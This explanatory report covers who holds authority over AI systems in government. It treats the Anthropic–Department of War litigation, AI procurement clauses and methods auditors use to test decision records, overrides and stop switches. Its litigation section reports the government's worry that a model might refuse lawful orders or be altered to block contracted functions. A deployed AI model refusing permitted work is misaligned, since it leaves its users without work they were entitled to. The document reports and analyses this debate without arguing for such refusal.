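In 2026 a disagreement over permitted uses of Anthropic's Claude models led to lawsuits between the company and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

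Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that talks between Anthropic and the Department of War broke down over the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In late February, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that if it didn't accept the department's terms, he might invoke the Defense Production Act or designate it a supply chain risk.

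Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but he expected the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. Two letters dated 3 March cited different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

According to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic argued that nobody could yet safely use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The company would supply Claude only if the government agreed to rule out both uses. Its argument rests partly on knowledge, since a developer may know better than a customer where its product fails, and partly on the freedom to choose what to sell.

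The government's case was about who commands the armed forces. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by MeriTalk, said the military needs full access to models in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's usage policy. A commander also can't plan around software that might refuse a lawful order.

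The two courts reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on 27 August. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department could still reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but couldn't turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign to punish the company.

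On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block functions the department considered authorised by contract. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its reasons were irrelevant to whether it posed a supply chain risk. They also had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. The department may therefore remove Claude and keep contractors from using it on its work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

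The case may not be over. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider it (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote that a rehearing was likely, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Both courts ruled on how the government may respond when it objects to a vendor's limits, not on who should set a model's permitted uses. The department could have taken the less drastic step of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment points out.

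The appeals court's reasoning bears on how to draft a contract. A customer can break a written limit on use, but a restriction built into the model takes effect whether or not the customer agrees, and the vendor might add another in the next update. A buyer worried about such restrictions needs clauses that let it approve updates and roll them back, as well as agreed terms of use. But no clause can make a vendor sell what it has decided not to sell, so the two sides have to agree on permitted uses before the buyer depends on the product.

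The US government has also considered using a standard clause to divide this authority. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for many agencies, published a draft in March 2026. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* reports that the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms. By June GSA had pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

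A vendor's limits can protect people whom the buyer's own rules don't. Suppose the invented agency's vendor prohibits customers from refusing a claim based on a score alone. This would benefit claimants, but they probably couldn't enforce a contract between two other parties, and the vendor could drop the limit if sales fell. The vendor might also prohibit customers from publishing test results, which would protect only the vendor. Protections that claimants need to rely on should therefore be in a statute.

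### Small vendors and clauses nobody enforces

Detailed clauses can favour large companies, which have lawyers to read them. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis software to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI model supplier complied with every provision, even though it had accepted the supplier's terms with a click and couldn't negotiate them. Small vendors raised a similar concern about disclosure with Kuehnert and colleagues. One worried that anything it wrote for a government "could get right into your competitor's hands".

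The objection is strongest against clauses that require vendors to reveal secrets or hold a small firm responsible for a large one's actions. GSA's June draft partly addressed it by protecting trade secrets, capping the cost of decommissioning a system, and requiring the government to give vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for breach.

That objection is weaker against clauses on authority. A vendor with ten employees can give notice of an update, wait for a signature and send a daily copy of the logs without revealing how its model works. Rollback is harder if the vendor builds on another company's model and that company retires the old version. In that case, the contract could require the vendor to pass on any notice it receives and to treat the replacement as a change that needs the agency's approval.

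Shared templates reduce legal work for both sides. Suppose a vendor sells to 40 cities and spends 30 hours on each city's contract, or 1,200 hours in total. If all 40 used the same addendum, the vendor might spend 30 hours on the first contract and three on each of the other 39, or 147 hours in total. The saving shrinks if every city edits the template, and most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts of GovAI's templates that mattered most to them.

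Joint purchasing also gives buyers more leverage, because a vendor may be able to do without one city's business but not that of 30. But cities that piggyback on another city's contract also copy its omissions. If the first city leaves out the rollback clause, the other 29 will probably lack one too. The group should therefore negotiate the clauses on authority before the first city signs.

Enforcement is difficult even for large buyers. A city that discovers an unapproved update could sue, but the case might take years, and the city would need the vendor's help in the meantime. Clauses work better when the buyer can enforce them itself. If the invented agency's own staff control the switch that installs new versions, the vendor can't lower the cut-off from 80 on its own. Nightly logs work the same way, as does a final payment that the agency withholds until it has the old data.

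Some duties, including help with appeals, can't work this way. For those, the agency has to be able to threaten to leave the vendor, which it can do only if it has kept its data, a fallback process and some staff who still know how to check a claim without a score.

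## How an auditor tests the record against practice

An entry in an authority record looks the same whether or not people follow it in practice. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether the record exists, whether it is accurate, and whether the people it names can use their powers.

An auditor who checks only that documents exist would find the entry recording Ruth Adler's power to stop the model and pass the invented agency. Checking the entry's accuracy takes longer, because the auditor has to confirm that Adler still holds her post and that Delegation 16 is still in force. Even if both are true, Adler may never have had a login that lets her switch the model off, and the only way to find out is to have her try.

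It makes sense for an auditor to begin with old files and test the live system last, when they know where to look and can disrupt less work.

### Tracing a sample of holds

The auditor draws a random sample of past decisions and traces each one to whoever held each power on that day. For a held claim, these are the person who set the cut-off, the reviewer who confirmed the hold and the officer who heard any appeal. Lena Moser's hold would pass if the auditor checked only the reviewer, but it would fail if the auditor also checked the cut-off, because Ines Laval had no power to lower it.

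The auditor should draw the sample herself, from a list she has checked for gaps. If the agency held 5,000 payments last year but has only 4,700 decision records, she should ask about the missing 300 before sampling.

Suppose the list is complete, she traces 60 of the 5,000 holds, and all 60 lead to authorised people. Some of the other 4,940 may still not. If a share *p* of all holds were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The auditor wants the largest *p* that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

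(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

She can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is at most about 4.9%, or roughly 240 unauthorised holds. A single failure among the 60 would raise that limit to about 7.7%, or some 380 holds. If she instead traced 300 holds and all were sound, the limit would be about 1.0%, or 50 holds, but at 20 minutes a trace the work would take 100 hours instead of 20.

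A random sample can also miss a small group. If one regional office made 200 of the 5,000 holds, a sample of 60 has about a 9% chance of including none of them. An auditor who suspects a particular office should sample it separately.

A trace establishes whose login confirmed the hold and whether that person had the power to do so, but even a perfect one can't show whether the reviewer thought about the case. A reviewer who clicked "confirm" without opening the payslips would pass just as one who spent half an hour on them would. Tracing all 5,000 holds would remove any doubt about the names but still wouldn't distinguish between these two reviewers.

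### Logs, interviews and planted errors

Next, the auditor compares the logs with people's written duties. She can see how long reviewers had files open and which documents they looked at. She should also compare the authority record with the software's list of permissions. Suppose the record authorizes two people to change the cut-off, but eleven accounts can do it, including three held by the vendor and one held by someone who left last year. That is nine more accounts than the record suggests, even if nobody has misused them.

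An auditor can't tell from logs alone why the recorded activity happened, and logs omit work that staff do outside the software. For example, a reviewer's phone call to a claimant may not appear in the logs.

Interviews can supply the explanation if staff feel free to talk. The auditor should choose interviewees from a staff list, meet them without their managers and leave their names out of the report. She should ask a reviewer when he last released a claim and what happened afterwards, because "Can you override the model?" is likely to get a yes. He might say that in March a team leader told everyone to "go easy on releases", but that nobody wrote the instruction down. His memory may be wrong, or he may dislike the team leader, so the auditor should check whether releases fell in March.

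The auditor can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting some. She might write 40 fictional claims that the model has wrongly held, each with payslips that explain the apparent mismatch in income, and add them to the queue over a month. She also needs 40 claims that the model was right to hold, because otherwise a reviewer who released everything would get a perfect result.

If reviewers release 12 of the 40 wrongly held claims, they caught 30% of the errors. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 47%. The test is the best available evidence of whether reviewers think about the files, but it covers only the kinds of error the auditor thought of, and fictional files may be easier or harder than real ones. It also takes reviewers' time away from real claimants, since 80 fictional files at half an hour each take 40 hours. Someone outside the team has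 to know about the test so that the agency doesn't pay a fictional claimant.

### Following an appeal and rehearsing a stop

A claimant may win an appeal and still not get her money. The auditor should therefore follow some successful appeals past the decision letter to check whether the arrears arrived, whether anyone corrected the tax record, and whether the model held the same claim again the next month. The auditor should also review some failed appeals to see whether the appeals officer had the evidence behind the score.

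One appeal that breaks down shows that something needs fixing. But if ten randomly chosen appeals all go smoothly, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same arithmetic as before. The test also leaves out people who never appealed.

An agency can measure for itself how long it takes to stop the model, but an auditor could set a harder test by asking Adler's deputy, Paul Stern, to suspend it on a day when Adler is on leave. The auditor should also watch the restart to check whether someone without authority can switch the model back on. A rehearsal shows that the switch works and that Stern knows where it is, but not whether he or Adler would use it the week after the minister had praised the model in parliament.

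### Nine Dutch algorithms in 2022

Public auditors have used some of these methods on real systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covered nine algorithms at nine organisations, including ones that helped award housing benefits and judge whether people were medically fit to drive. The auditors chose them partly for their risk and their effect on people. They assessed each against basic requirements that the Court had published in *Understanding algorithms* (2021).

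Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. Because the auditors had looked for risky systems, the result can't show how many Dutch government algorithms overall would have failed.

Two of the Court's findings directly concern who holds authority. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so they couldn't have known who was able to change it. The Court's summary mentions no test of whether an official could overrule or stop an algorithm, but the Court does warn that stopping one has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm for assessing personal budget applications, its staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible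 misuse.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's next survey was much broader but relied on self-reporting. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations listed 433 AI systems and said they hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. These answers are evidence only about documentation. The Court also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, which is a good reason not to rely on what they report about themselves.

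### Incomplete lists and a panel that never met

Recent audits of the Australian and US tax agencies also dealt mainly with documents and governance. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported on the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models of its own in use. The auditors examined policies, model documentation and two years of senior committee minutes. They found that 74% of the models had no completed data ethics assessment, and that the tax office hadn't always defined who was accountable for a particular model.

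The tax office's account of its AI was also incomplete. In September 2024 it told the auditors that it had declared all its uses of AI. In October it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, starting in 2016. In January 2025 it told the auditors about commercial software with AI built in. An auditor who sampled decisions only from the declared systems would have missed any that involved these other tools.

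In November 2021 the tax office set up a panel to handle data ethics issues that staff referred upwards, but by April 2024 nobody had convened it. Most models lacked a finished ethics assessment, so it is more likely that issues never reached the panel than that there were none to refer.

Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh called this work on governance a first step. She wrote that her office, the Australian National Audit Office, needed more knowledge, methods and skills to test how AI tools operate in practice. Its later audit, *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, may come closer to doing so. The audit's criteria include whether Services Australia is implementing selected automated systems effectively and checking the quality of their decisions. The office invited evidence from the public until 26 July 2026.

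The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the IRS's inventory of AI uses was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled employees. The inventory omitted several tools that, according to officials, the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases. GAO also found that several bodies oversaw individual uses of AI but none managed AI investments across the agency. This last finding concerns authority over spending and doesn't establish who could overrule a tool that selected someone for an audit.

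### Who decides on a benefit advance

The UK's National Audit Office came closer to individual decisions in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), which examined whether the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had an effective approach to overpayments. Since May 2022 the department has used a model to flag risky requests for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. If a request scores above a threshold, the department withholds payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The caseworker doesn't see the score or know whether the model flagged the request, and some files come from a random control group.

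The auditors reported that staff, not the model, decide whether to pay. Dunton's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP’s fraud strategy, NAO warns* quotes a minister, Andrew Western, as saying that final fraud and error decisions are "always made by a human".

The auditors based their account of the model on the department's documents and interviews with its officials. They visited two service centres, but the visits were to observe Pension Credit claims and a separate programme of case reviews. Their published method doesn't include tracing individual advances to the caseworkers who decided them. The report is therefore good evidence of how the department designed the process, but weaker evidence that caseworkers reach their own view. The design is better than the invented agency's because it prevents reviewers from deferring to the score by hiding it from them.

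DWP's fairness analysis has a similar weakness. The department compared how often the model flagged people in each group with how often caseworkers then confirmed fraud, and found that the model referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals. But the department treated the caseworkers' findings as correct. If caseworkers wrongly confirmed fraud more often in one group, the model would look fairer to that group than it was. Planted cases could test for this, because the auditor would know which claims were honest.

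In the programme of case reviews, the auditors found that staff at a contractor, TP, may review a claim but can't make decisions on the minister's behalf, so they pass any case that needs a decision to DWP. TP reviewed nearly 155,000 cases between September 2024 and March 2025. To test whether this limit matters in practice, an auditor could sample the cases that TP passed on and count how often DWP staff departed from TP's conclusions.

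### A discretion nobody exercised

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) provides the best recent evidence on whether officials used their powers, though it involves automated rules rather than AI. It investigated how two Australian agencies cancelled payments to job seekers who repeatedly missed compulsory tasks such as appointments.

Before 2022, an official had to reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that year made this discretionary, so the official also had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling. But the agencies didn't update the computer system, which went on to cancel 964 people's payments automatically.

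Officials at Services Australia formally had the discretion, but nobody had exercised it in these cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful and that quality checks at both agencies had missed the problem. A check that compared each cancellation with the system's rules would have passed all 964, because the system was following its rules, which were out of date. An auditor who looked for the person who had considered each job seeker's circumstances would have found nobody.

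The head of the employment department ordered a pause on 4 July 2024. The system then automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section of the law, and the department didn't pause those cancellations until 24 September. In a rehearsal, an auditor should therefore check whether the system still issues decisions after the stop, including by routes that the order didn't mention.

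### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Institutions can also pay a private certifier to assess them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Top management must assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and communicate them to staff. It must also make someone responsible for ensuring that the system meets the standard and for reporting on the system's performance. An annex lists further controls, such as defining AI roles and giving people a way to report concerns. An organisation must justify leaving out any of these controls.

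A certificate means that an outside body examined this management system and found that it met the requirements. Certifiers also look for evidence that staff follow the procedures, and they return for regular checks. But a certificate doesn't show that any particular decision was correct or that the person who made it had the legal power to make it. The organisation decides which roles it needs, and the standard doesn't require a separate entry for each power over a system. The invented agency could probably get a certificate with a document that made reviewers responsible for checking held claims, even if they had only three minutes for each file.

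A certificate's scope may also cover only some of an organisation's activities. Any certificate the vendor holds applies to how the vendor manages its own AI work, so it can't show whether the agency's reviewers are able to release a claim. A buyer should read the scope and ask for the latest audit report before relying on the certificate.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

An organisation that wants a certificate chooses the certifier, pays it and can hire a different one next time. International rules prohibit certifiers from advising a client on the management system they certify, but the certifier still has a reason to keep the client happy. Employers covered by New York City's hiring law also choose their own bias auditors, and the State Comptroller found possible problems with the independence of some of them.

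Internal auditors know the institution better but work for it. In *AI in Public Sector Procurement*, Wamsley (2025) suggests that they evaluate and clarify decision rights and escalation paths, and urges them to act as advisers. Their advice would be useful while the agency was writing its authority record. But an auditor who had helped decide who could change the cut-off would later be auditing her own advice, so somebody else should audit that part.

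National audit offices don't depend on repeat business from the bodies they examine. The head of the UK's office is an officer of the House of Commons, and the office is independent of government. Auditors may still need help from the bodies they examine to develop their methods. The Dutch auditors consulted government organisations when writing their requirements, and the Australian Taxation Office said it had helped its auditors benchmark their approach to similar audits. Consultation makes the criteria more practical and harder to dispute afterwards, though an agency is unlikely to suggest a test it expects to fail.

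The invented agency could let its ministry choose the auditor for a fixed term, agree on the fee before the work starts, and commit to publishing the report whatever the findings.

The auditor also needs access to the vendor's systems, which depends on the audit rights in the contract. A list of accounts, the settings history and a way to submit test claims are usually enough to answer questions about authority, and she rarely needs the model's code. The vendor may reasonably refuse to show her other customers' data. If it also refuses to show her the list of accounts, she should report that she couldn't establish who can change the cut-off.

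Access is of little use to people who can't interpret what they see. US officials told GAO that they struggled to get data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals, according to beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. The Dutch National Office for Identity Data couldn't independently verify that its own algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests questions that audit committees can ask without technical training, such as whether accountability is clear for AI in other companies' products and how managers will decide whether to stop a pilot. A manager can give a reassuring answer to either question, so a committee would still need someone to test it.

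### After an adverse finding

Audited bodies often accept the findings. The Dutch state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on their shortcomings, and the Australian Taxation Office agreed to all seven of its auditors' recommendations. Agreeing does not guarantee that a body will make the changes, however, and some bodies refuse. In an earlier report, GAO recommended, among other things, that the Office of Management and Budget include identifying responsible AI officials in its guidance to agencies. One agency rejected the recommendation addressed to it, and the Office of Management and Budget disputed one of the two it received. GAO still considered the recommendations warranted, but it cannot impose them.

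A finding can also recur for decades. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) contains a qualified opinion on DWP's accounts for the 38th year in a row, meaning that the office's head, Gareth Davies, approved them only with a serious exception. His opinion covers legal authority, because he has to assess whether payments conform to the legislation that authorises them. The department estimates that it overpaid 6.0% of its benefit spending, excluding the State Pension, in 2025–26.

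Davies is considering raising his threshold for fraud and error above 1%, because he thinks a rate below 1% is unfeasible under the current benefits system. A department has little reason to aim for a threshold it can't reach. But if he raises it far enough, the qualification could disappear without any payment becoming more accurate.

Davies and the department also disagree about who is responsible for some of the errors. When a claimant misreports income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error, even though it has the correct figure in its records. Auditors have objected to this since 2018–19. Davies still thinks these are official errors, and the department has not changed how it classifies them. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 by failing to consider income from other benefits.

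The invented agency should decide before an audit who must respond to the findings and by when. If 3 of 60 traced holds turn out to be unauthorised, the agency has to correct those three and look for similar cases, as it would after a successful appeal. The same rate across 5,000 holds would mean about 250 unauthorised holds. The auditor should then test again with a new sample, since staff will probably have tidied up the original 60 files.
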